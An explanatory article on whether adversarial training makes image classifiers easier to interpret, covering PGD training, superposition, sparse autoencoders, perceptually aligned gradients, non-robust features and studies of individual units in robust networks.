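# Does adversarial training make neural networks easier to interpret mechanistically?

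## What is adversarial training, and what would make a network easier to interpret?

Adversarial training is a way to make neural networks harder to fool. For each training input, an attack algorithm searches for a small change that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, and the network then learns to answer correctly on the changed input. The method comes from work on security and reliability. Researchers in a different field, mechanistic interpretability, try to explain a network's outputs from its internal parts by working out what each part responds to and how the parts combine.

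Since about 2019, many researchers have claimed that adversarially trained networks ("robust models") are easier for people to understand than ordinarily trained ones ("standard models"). *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on robustness, noted that much work already relied on this idea, but the review itself treated it as a hypothesis that still needed confirming. Confirming it is difficult partly because "easier to understand" has meant several different things, and a network can improve on one of them without improving on another.

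### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and found that the same altered images tended to fool other networks, including networks trained on different data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a method for making them that takes little computation, and an explanation of why they exist. In one demonstration, shifting the pixel values in a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record changed the classifier's answer.

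Their explanation is mostly that small changes to many inputs add up. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ input values, and the weights have average size $m$. An attacker who moves every input by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With values between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon = 4/255$ and $m = 0.01$, the sum shifts by about 24. If the attacker instead picks each direction at random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is about 0.06.

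So resistance to random noise is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A standard network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Training on randomly perturbed digits left the error rate at 86% to 90%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

### The training objective

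Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a measure of how wrong the network is on input $x$ with correct label $y$. The now standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

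The inner part is an attack that holds the weights fixed and searches for the change $\delta$, no larger than the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss most. The outer part trains the network as usual, but on $x+\delta$ instead of $x$.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small step:

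$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which brings any point outside the budget back to the nearest point inside it. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 8 on the usual 0–255 colour scale and took seven steps of size 2. The attack can then move a colour value of 100, for example, anywhere between 92 and 108. It starts from a random point in that range, say 103. While the gradient is positive, meaning that a higher value increases the loss, each step adds 2, taking the value to 105 and then 107. The next step would reach 109, so the projection returns the value to 108. The algorithm adjusts every value in the image this way at once and recomputes the gradient before each step.

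After the attack, the training algorithm updates the weights using the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, so the support for the method is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

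Training against weaker attacks takes less computation but doesn't make networks robust to stronger ones, at least at large budgets. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against it at a large budget overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD.

A budget also has to specify a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the $L_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Different norms permit quite different attacks. On a 224-by-224 color image with values between 0 and 1, an $L_2$ budget of 3 lets the attacker switch nine values from 0 to 1, or shift all 150,528 values by about 2/255. An $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 rules out the first attack but lets the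 attacker shift every value about twice as far as in the second.

Adversarial training can also perturb the hidden layers instead of the input. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this, activations with no upper limit grew until a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered.

### What robustness costs

Robust models classify ordinary images less accurately than standard models do. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with a robust version trained under an $L_2$ budget of 3. On clean images from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, accuracy was 76.1% for the standard model and 57.9% for the robust one. Under a PGD attack, it was 0.4% for the standard model and 36.1% for the robust one.

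Those figures are now out of date, though much of the interpretability evidence comes from models of that generation. The most robust ImageNet model on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, reaches 78.8% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, at an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). Chen and colleagues used a different norm and a different attack, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, did better, reaching 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy with a billion-parameter model and more than a billion training images. They trained the model only against $L_\infty$ attacks. It did about as well against $L_2$ attacks, at 70.4%, but reached only 46.7% against $L_1$ attacks.

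Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy, though by less than it used to. Across the 30 robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison, clean accuracy averages 8.5 points below that of the same architecture after ordinary training. Training also takes longer because every update needs several extra passes through the network to build the attack. Wang and colleagues cite estimates of 3 to 30 times the ordinary training time.

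A robust model is also less accurate than a standard one, so a difference between their internals might come from either the robustness or the lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by running many of their tests only on images that both networks classify correctly, which for the ResNet-50 pair left 27,343 of the 50,000 validation images.

### Units, features and superposition

The first hint that adversarial training might help with interpretation is nearly as old as the method. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked in passing that the weights of their adversarially trained digit classifier had become "significantly more localized and interpretable". They based this on pictures of the weights, which was reasonable for a small network, but deep networks need a more systematic approach.

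A natural place to start interpreting a network is the unit, a single neuron or channel. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes network dissection, a method that matches units to visual concepts. The method found units that respond to trees, for example, in networks that had never been taught the concept of a tree. A unit that responds to one kind of thing is called monosemantic, but many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of thing and no short description fits them. In the paper that named adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues had already doubted that single units were the right place to look, and argued that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations.

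Most current work takes a version of that view. A layer's activations form a vector with one number per unit. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and it corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. If features with directions $W_1, W_2, \ldots$ are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$. A monosemantic unit is the special case in which a feature's direction lies along that unit's axis.

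A layer with $n$ units can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks use this extra room to represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

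Superposition causes interference between features. A feature's reading is the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. In the pentagon, if only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbours each read 0.31, and the two features on the far side each read −0.81. A nonlinearity with a threshold of 0.31 removes all four false readings. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, each reads only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62. No threshold can remove feature 2's reading and keep the other two. Superposition is therefore useful only if features rarely occur together, which is why it appears when features are sparse.

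### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

If features are sparse, there is some hope of recovering them from a layer that has mixed them together. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose on the activations $a$ of a layer they want to study:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

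The first equation is the encoder, which turns the activations into a code $z$ with many more entries than the layer has units. Most of these entries are zero (ReLU sets negative numbers to zero). The second equation is the decoder, which rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, the SAE's dictionary of directions. Training reduces the reconstruction error $\|a-\hat a\|^2$ and keeps the code sparse, either by penalizing large codes or by allowing only a fixed number of nonzero entries. The average number of nonzero entries per input is called L0.

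In the pentagon, a good SAE would have five dictionary entries. When only feature 1 is present, its encoder would do the thresholding described above, leave one nonzero entry (an L0 of 1), and rebuild both activations from one direction. In a real layer, nobody knows the right number of entries in advance, so the researcher has to choose one. The researcher also chooses how strongly to encourage sparsity, and encouraging it more lowers L0 but increases the reconstruction error. A lower L0 on a robust model is therefore hard to interpret unless the reconstruction error is about the same on the standard model. The dictionary is also only an estimate, and an entry may fit the activations well without being anything the network uses.

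SAEs describe what a layer represents, but not how the network computes with it. To study the computation, researchers look for a circuit, the part of the network's computational graph that carries out a given behaviour. For example, suppose a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". Some components carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. Those components and the connections between them are the circuit for this behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers keep its activations from the original prompt, replace all other activations with those from a corrupted prompt such as "The key to the cabinet", and measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is the share of the model's preference for "are" that remains.

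### Four things "easier to interpret" can mean

The evidence on robust models uses all of these tools, and it comes down to four separate claims.

| Claim about robust models | What researchers examine |
| --- | --- |
| Their gradients look sensible | Whether the gradient of the output with respect to the input, drawn as a picture, resembles the object in the image |
| People can predict their units | Whether a person who has seen some inputs that activate a unit can pick out others that will |
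| Their features are fewer or overlap less | How many features a layer uses, and how much their directions interfere |
| Their circuits are smaller | How few components suffice to reproduce a behaviour faithfully |

There is no general reason to expect a network with sensible input gradients to have readable internals. Gradients with respect to the input depend only on the function that the network computes from input to output, and very different internals can compute the same function. Elhage and colleagues give a simple example. Where no nonlinearity intervenes, one can multiply a layer's activations by an invertible matrix $M$ and the next layer's weights by $M^{-1}$ without changing the model's behaviour or its input gradients. But a dimension that represented one feature may now mix many. Sensible gradients might still be a sign of readable internals, but checking this requires examining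 the internals directly.

Sensible gradients don't prove that a robust model sees roughly what people see. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,008 generated images, each built so that two robust ImageNet classifiers favoured different labels, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched a person's choice about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%). An average near 50% follows from the design, since exactly one of the two classifiers must agree with the person on each image, so that average isn't evidence that the models see differently from people.

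The better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They matched individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. So robust models share a good deal with human vision on these images, but clearly less than people share with one another.

Low overlap between features does not guarantee readable units. If a layer of two units represents two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the units' axes, there is no superposition or interference, yet both units respond to both features, and a study of single units would call them polysemantic. A unit can also become easier to predict because it detects something simpler, rather than because features overlap less. Chen and colleagues found that units in robust networks shift towards low-level patterns such as textures and colours. Whether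 this helps depends on what the researcher wants to explain. If the question is how the network recognises a lion, clean texture detectors may just move the difficulty to a later layer.

Circuit size is the number of components in a circuit, regardless of what each one represents. Ten components that each mix dozens of features could take longer to understand than a hundred that each represent a single feature.

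A network can also score well on several of these measures by doing less. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some learned to predict the same class for every image, even though the same architectures learned to classify accurately under ordinary training. Such a network needs no features to reach its answer, and almost any part of it could be removed without changing its behaviour. Counts of features or components are therefore of little use without the model's accuracy.

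## Why did robust image models come to be seen as more interpretable?

*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) proposed adversarial training as a way to make networks interpretable, but later work usually cites a result from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), a paper mainly about accuracy. In it, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and drew it as an image, so that the strongest pixels are those where a small change would alter the loss most. The images looked like noise for standard models but showed the object's edges and outlines for robust models, with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping extreme values.

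They then ran PGD with a budget much larger than the one used in training. On a standard model, the attacked image still looked like the original with noise added. On a robust model it often looked like a member of another class, and blending it with the original gave plausible images in between.

Their explanation was that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore changes that people also ignore, so it relies on things people can see. They called the experiments exploratory. Their evidence was a set of example images, and they did not measure how closely the gradients matched what people look at.

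### Why a robust model drops weak features

The same paper has a small mathematical model in which a standard learner and a robust learner rely on different features. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 900, each a random number with mean $0.1y$ and variance 1.

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has the same mean, $0.1y$, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{900}$, about 0.033. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. Training for accuracy alone will favor this average over the strong feature.

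Now suppose an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.2. Pushing each weak feature 0.2 against the label changes its mean from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.8 at worst and keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier in this setting with an error rate of at most $\delta$ on clean data has an accuracy of at most $19\delta$ under attack, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

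The gradient of a linear classifier with respect to its input is its weights. In this model, the standard learner's gradient is spread thinly over 900 features, while the robust learner's is concentrated on one. This is a simplified version of what the gradient images showed.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, showed how adversarial training shrinks the weights on weak features in one-layer networks. They defined a feature's strength $a$ as the average of the feature times the label. For a group of features that are independent of the rest given the label, they proved that an average training step grows the weights by at most a positive multiple of $a - \varepsilon$, if the weights have the right sign. For the 900 weak features, $a - \varepsilon$ is 0.1 − 0.2, which is negative, so their weights shrink towards zero.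 In ordinary training, $\varepsilon$ is 0, so these weights can grow. For the strong feature, $a$ is 0.9, so the bound is positive in both kinds of training.

They also tested deep networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. They mainly used integrated gradients, which gives each pixel a share of the credit for an output by adding up gradients along a straight path from a blank image to the real one. They measured how concentrated the credit was with the Gini index, which runs from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (all on one pixel). On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the index by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57 points. An $L_1$ penalty, which pushes weights towards zero directly, raised the index by 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51 points. With logistic regression on two tabular datasets, the two methods did about equally well, as one would expect if sparse weights were the whole explanation.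 Adversarial training's advantage on CIFAR-10 means that something besides sparse weights must contribute in deep networks.

A concentrated explanation is shorter, but it isn't necessarily more accurate or easier to understand. Some measures are also defined in a way that favours robust models. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) looks for small sets of pixels that, when held fixed, guarantee the prediction even if the other pixels vary within a limit. These sets tended to be smaller for an adversarially trained digit classifier. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its prediction under this kind of variation, so fewer pixels need to be held fixed.

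### Non-robust features in real images

Real photographs might contain nothing like the 900 weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to show that they do. In their framework a feature is any function $f$ from an image to a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label on average, that is, if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed change to each image:

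$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful non-robust feature is positively correlated with the label on ordinary inputs but not under attack. Each of the 900 weak features fits this definition, because an attack changes its correlation from 0.1 to −0.1.

In their best-known experiment, they trained a network on images that all look mislabelled. They took a training image, for example of a dog, chose a target class such as "cat", and altered the image slightly until a standard model classified it as a cat. They stored the altered image with the label "cat", although people still see a dog. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

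They picked the target class at random in one version of the dataset, while in the other they always assigned each class to the same wrong class, so every dog was relabeled "cat". They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet's animal photographs into nine broad groups.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
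| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most striking result is the 43.7% in the bottom row, since guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. A network that had learned from the visible animal would call every dog in the test set a cat and score close to zero. The network must therefore have learned from the tiny alterations, and what it learned must also be present in ordinary photographs of the right class.

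On this account, networks trained on similar data pick up similar non-robust features, which is why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures and found that the better an architecture learned from the fixed-relabelling dataset, the more often adversarial examples from the original model fooled it.

One objection came from Gabriel Goh, who showed that the alterations in the random version also leak a little robust information, which accounts for a small part of the accuracy. Leakage can't explain the accuracy in the fixed version, where the robust features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran raised another objection by building adversarial examples that don't exploit non-robust features, and networks can't learn anything general from those. So non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, but probably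 not the only one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes overlap between features as another.

The paper added an argument to the visual evidence that robust models are more interpretable. If a standard model relies on patterns that people can't see, a faithful explanation of its answers has to include those patterns, so it won't make sense to people. Any explanation that does make sense will leave out part of what the model uses. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that making models interpretable requires changing how they are trained. The argument is good, but relying on visible patterns isn't enough to make a model interpretable, because the model can still combine them in ways that nobody can follow.

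### Recovering images from representations

Another experiment in the same paper removed the non-robust features from the training set. For each training image, the researchers started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until a robust model's second-to-last layer responded the same way to both images. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network with good accuracy both on clean images and under attack. When the researchers used a standard model instead of the robust one, the adjusted images mostly still looked like the starting images, and networks trained on them had almost no robustness.

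Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, a paper from the same group, made this procedure its main subject. Write $R(x)$ for the activations of the second-to-last layer on image $x$. Given a source image $x_1$ and a target image $x_2$, the procedure searches for a change $\delta$ to the source that minimises

$$\|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

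With a standard ResNet-50, the search produces an image that still looks like the source, even though its representation is nearly identical to the target's. With a robust ResNet-50, the resulting image looks like the target, though it is not an exact copy, whichever source the search starts from. This also works for targets from classes that were not in the network's training data.

The effect extends well beyond the small changes that adversarial training teaches the network to resist, so it doesn't follow trivially from that training. The researchers tested this by limiting how far the search could move from the source. The standard model's representation could match the target's within a small distance, but the robust model's couldn't until the distance was far larger than the limit used in its training.

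The other main result concerns feature visualisation, which searches for an image that makes one unit respond as strongly as possible. A plain search on standard networks usually gives meaningless patterns, so researchers add regularisers, which are extra terms or random transformations that steer the search towards natural-looking images. Researchers then can't tell how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the regulariser. Engstrom and colleagues got recognisable pictures from the plain search on robust networks. Different starting images led to the same concept for a given unit, and that concept also appeared in the test images that activated the unit most. They could also add a feature such as stripes to an existing photograph by stopping the search early.

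### Do the images look right to people?

The researchers judged most of these results by eye. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, tested other people, though only twelve. Metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart, and the study tested whether a model's metamers are also metamers for people.

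The researchers used the standard and robust ResNet-50 models that the earlier group had released. Starting from noise, they generated images that matched each model's representation of a photograph. Participants kept their eyes on the centre of a screen while images flashed for a tenth of a second at various distances from it. In one task, they saw three images in turn and picked the odd one out, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In the other, they saw an image at the centre and then chose which of two images off to the side matched it.

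People could tell the standard model's images from the originals almost perfectly at every position. With the robust model's images, their accuracy fell towards chance as the images moved further from the centre of their vision. The same happened with images from an existing model of peripheral vision, which the researchers had tuned to produce a similar amount of distortion.

So the robust model preserves roughly what people pick up about an image in peripheral vision, which is coarse and texture-like. The standard model doesn't do this. Still, the robust model's resemblance to human vision is weaker than the published pictures might suggest. Harrington and Deza note, citing 2021 work by Jenelle Feather and colleagues, that these images still look quite different from the originals when people look straight at them.

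### Explanations of the aligned gradients

Several groups tried to explain why robust models have gradients that look like the object. The neatest result is for linear classifiers. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, defined the alignment between an image $x$ and the gradient of the classifier's score $f$ as

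$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla f(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

This is the length of the image's projection onto the gradient's direction. It is large when the gradient, drawn as a picture, resembles the image or its negative.

For a linear classifier $f(x) = \langle x, z\rangle$, the gradient is $z$ everywhere, and the decision boundary is where $f$ equals zero. The shortest path to the boundary runs along $z$, and each unit of distance changes $f$ by $\|z\|$, so the distance is $|\langle x, z\rangle|/\|z\|$. This is the same as the alignment $\alpha(x)$, so a linear classifier of this form is harder to attack on a given image when its gradient looks more like that image. For example, the two-pixel image (3, 4) has length 5. With weights (1, 0), both the alignment and the distance to the boundary are 3. With weights (3, 4), which match the image, both are 5, the largest value possible.

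The equality fails in deep networks for several reasons. Adding a constant offset $b$ to the score moves the boundary without changing the gradient, so the distance can differ from the alignment by up to $|b|/\|z\|$. With many classes, the distance depends on the gap between the top-scoring class and its closest competing class, while the usual picture shows only the top-scoring class's gradient. The network is also linear only within small regions, and the nearest boundary usually lies outside the region containing the image. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives a related limit for networks treated as locally linear, in which the distance to the boundary is at most the length of the input plus a term for the offsets.

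Etmann and colleagues trained networks of increasing robustness on MNIST and ImageNet to see how much of the link between robustness and alignment remained. They penalised the size of the gradient, a known defence, instead of using adversarial training. Median alignment rose steadily with median robustness on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

The two datasets differed more for individual images. Within an MNIST model, images with better-aligned gradients were also further from the boundary, but within an ImageNet model there was no visible correlation. The inner product of image and gradient also had a median of about zero on ImageNet, so the gradient pointed away from the image about as often as towards it. A clear gradient picture for one photograph therefore gives no information about how hard that photograph is to attack. The theory explains only an average difference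 between whole models, and only approximately.

#### Boundaries

In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) compared the gradient with the nearest decision boundary instead of with the image. The smallest change that flips the answer is along the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it, so the normal is a reasonable explanation of the answer. In a standard network, the gradient at an image may instead be normal to the extension of some other boundary that doesn't reach that part of the space. This mismatch is small if the gradient changes slowly. If it changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the gradient at the image differs from the one at the boundary by at most $\lambda$ times the distance from the image to the boundary.

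On ImageNet, the average gap between the two gradients was 8.48 for a standard model and 0.41 for a robust model trained with an $L_2$ budget of 3. For models trained with $L_\infty$ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, it was 2.25 and 1.61. If the gradients were not first scaled to the same length, the gap would also shrink when they got shorter, so these numbers may overstate the change in direction.

Gradients closer to the boundary normal were only sometimes better at picking out the labelled object. Across four measures of how well they did so, the correlation with closeness to the normal was 0.40, 0.46, −0.19 and 0.07. The paper proposed finding the nearest adversarial example first, then collecting gradients along the path from it to the image. This gave sharper and more concentrated explanations even on standard models. A better way of computing explanations can therefore provide some of what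 people liked about robust models' explanations without adversarial training.

#### Directions that leave the data

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) gave the fullest account. "Perceptually aligned gradients" had become the usual name for the whole phenomenon, although researchers used it both for gradients that highlight the object and for the ability to generate images by following gradients. Models made robust with random noise also had such gradients, so adversarial training wasn't essential.

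Their account starts from the idea that natural images fill only a thin, curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. Most random changes to a photograph lead off this surface, to images no camera would produce. One can split any gradient into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it. Suppose the surface runs along the first of two axes and the gradient is (3, 1). The off-surface part then holds 1/10 of the gradient's squared length. For small random noise, the average squared change in the output is proportional to the gradient's squared length, so off-surface noise also causes 1/10 of the total effect. The paper's first theorem is that these two fractions are equal in general in the limit of small noise, so a model is relatively robust to off-surface changes exactly when its gradients lie mostly along the surface.

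Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction, so it is harder to explain why it should produce this pattern. The suggested explanation is that a model has to respond to some changes along the surface to tell classes apart, so reducing that sensitivity raises the ordinary loss. Reducing off-surface sensitivity doesn't raise the loss, so training does that first. Srinivas and colleagues argue this for a gradient penalty and for linear models, and acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for networks in general.

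The experiments fit the argument. In ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with three different robustness methods, including PGD training, off-surface sensitivity fell first while on-surface sensitivity and accuracy held roughly steady. As robustness increased further, the models lost on-surface sensitivity too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The researchers also compared the models' gradients with those of a diffusion model, a generative model that estimates which changes make an image more natural. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined. More robustness therefore improves the gradients only up to a point, after which the model loses sensitivity to information it needs.

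This account doesn't fully fit the one based on non-robust features. The mislabelled-image experiment indicates that the patterns a robust model stops using are useful on ordinary photographs, so losing them should reduce accuracy from the start. In the manifold account, what the model loses first is useless. Both could be happening. The method of estimating the surface also matters. Srinivas and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, and compression may discard faint but predictive patterns. Some non-robust features could then count as off-surface even though they are part of the data.

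By 2026 researchers were using aligned gradients as a tool. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to find realistic changes to an image that would alter a classifier's answer. The same property can help an attacker reconstruct private training data. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), the gradients of adversarially trained face recognition models traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

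Other recent measurements are much less favorable to robust models. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) considers all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class and compares the main directions in which they vary with those of natural images. The match was no better than chance for standard models and only slightly better for the most robust ones. A robust model's gradient at a photograph can look sensible even if the model also assigns a huge range of inputs to a class they look nothing like.

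### From input and output to internal computation

All of this evidence concerns how a network's output depends on its input, or what information its representations keep. Even the gradients are less informative than they look. Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret showed in 2021 that the gradients of a standard classifier's class scores can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. The classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between these scores, so adding the same function of the input to every score changes each score's gradient but not the probabilities. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) therefore uses a robust classifier to guide image generation, on the grounds that the attack in adversarial training depends on the gradients. But the attack uses only the gradient of the loss, which the added function doesn't affect, so adversarial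 training can't determine the gradients of individual class scores, which many saliency maps show.

Representation inversion also can't show whether individual units are readable, because it depends only on distances between activation vectors. If the invertible matrix in the example from Elhage and colleagues is a rotation, it preserves those distances, so inversion would recover exactly the same images whether the units were readable or mixed. The metamer experiments would also give the same results.

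Feature visualisation is the exception, because it maximises one unit at a time and a rotation would spoil the pictures. It provides the only direct evidence from this period on whether the parts of a robust network are readable. But Engstrom and colleagues applied it only to the last layer before the output, where one would expect units to be closest to the classes. They also relied on their own judgement of the pictures, and even when a person can recognise what activates a unit most, they may not be able to predict what else will activate it.

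## Are single neurons in robust networks easier for people to understand?

Several studies have examined hidden units, which Engstrom and colleagues did not do, and some of these studies tested people with no stake in the result. Their results conflict on whether robust units are easier to understand, largely because the studies measure different things.

### Units that keep their meaning under attack

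The earliest of these studies, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, first examined units in standard networks. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues made 500,000 adversarial images by attacking three ImageNet classifiers at once. For each unit, they collected the 1% of ordinary images and the 1% of adversarial images that activated it most. On ordinary images, one unit in the image classifier VGG-16 seemed to detect bird heads. On adversarial images, it responded to all sorts of objects that the network misclassified as birds, but not to real birds that the network misclassified as something else. The researchers concluded that such units respond to the class the network will predict, regardless of what the image shows.

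To check this across many units, they compared three sets of classes for each one: the true classes of its top ordinary images, the true classes of its top adversarial images, and the wrong classes that the attack aimed for. Related classes counted as partial matches. Two classes $d$ steps apart in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, received a weight of $\exp(-d^2/2)$, so classes two steps apart counted as a 14% match and classes four steps apart hardly matched at all.

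A unit that detects birds should respond to them in both ordinary and adversarial images. In standard networks, the more a unit seemed to specialise in one kind of object, the less often that object appeared in the adversarial images that activated the unit most, and the more often those images were designed to be misclassified as it. After adversarial training, specialised units responded to the same kinds of object in both sets of images. Top-1 accuracy on ordinary images fell by two to five percentage points.

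This evidence is weaker than it looks. Dong and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises any difference between the activations of a network's last convolutional layer on an image and on its attacked version, so the training directly rewarded the consistency they then measured. They also reused adversarial images made to fool the original networks. New adversarial images still fooled the retrained networks easily. For example, a single-step attack of size 5 on the 0–255 colour scale cut VGG-16's accuracy to 10%. Units that were consistent on the old images might not be consistent on images made to fool the retrained networks.

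If the result holds up, the training made the description of the bird-head unit more likely to stay true under attack. That matters to someone who wants to rely on the description, but the unit was already easy to describe from ordinary photographs, and the training didn't make it easier.

### Simpler patterns, fewer objects

Chen and colleagues studied what units detect in networks made robust by adversarial training without any extra term. They compared standard and robust versions of the ImageNet classifiers AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50.

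They first tested which cues the whole networks rely on, using images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's silhouette filled with elephant skin. When a network's answer matched either the shape or the texture, the robust networks chose the shape 67% of the time on average, and the standard ones 25%.

| Share of answers that followed the shape | Standard | Robust |
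| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 26.4% | 65.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 25.1% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 70.4% |

Tests on altered photographs gave similar results. The researchers used photographs that both versions of ResNet-50 had classified correctly. When they cut each photograph into patches and shuffled them, which destroys the shape, the standard network still got 58% right and the robust one 34%. When they left only a silhouette, the standard network got 4% right and the robust one 22%.

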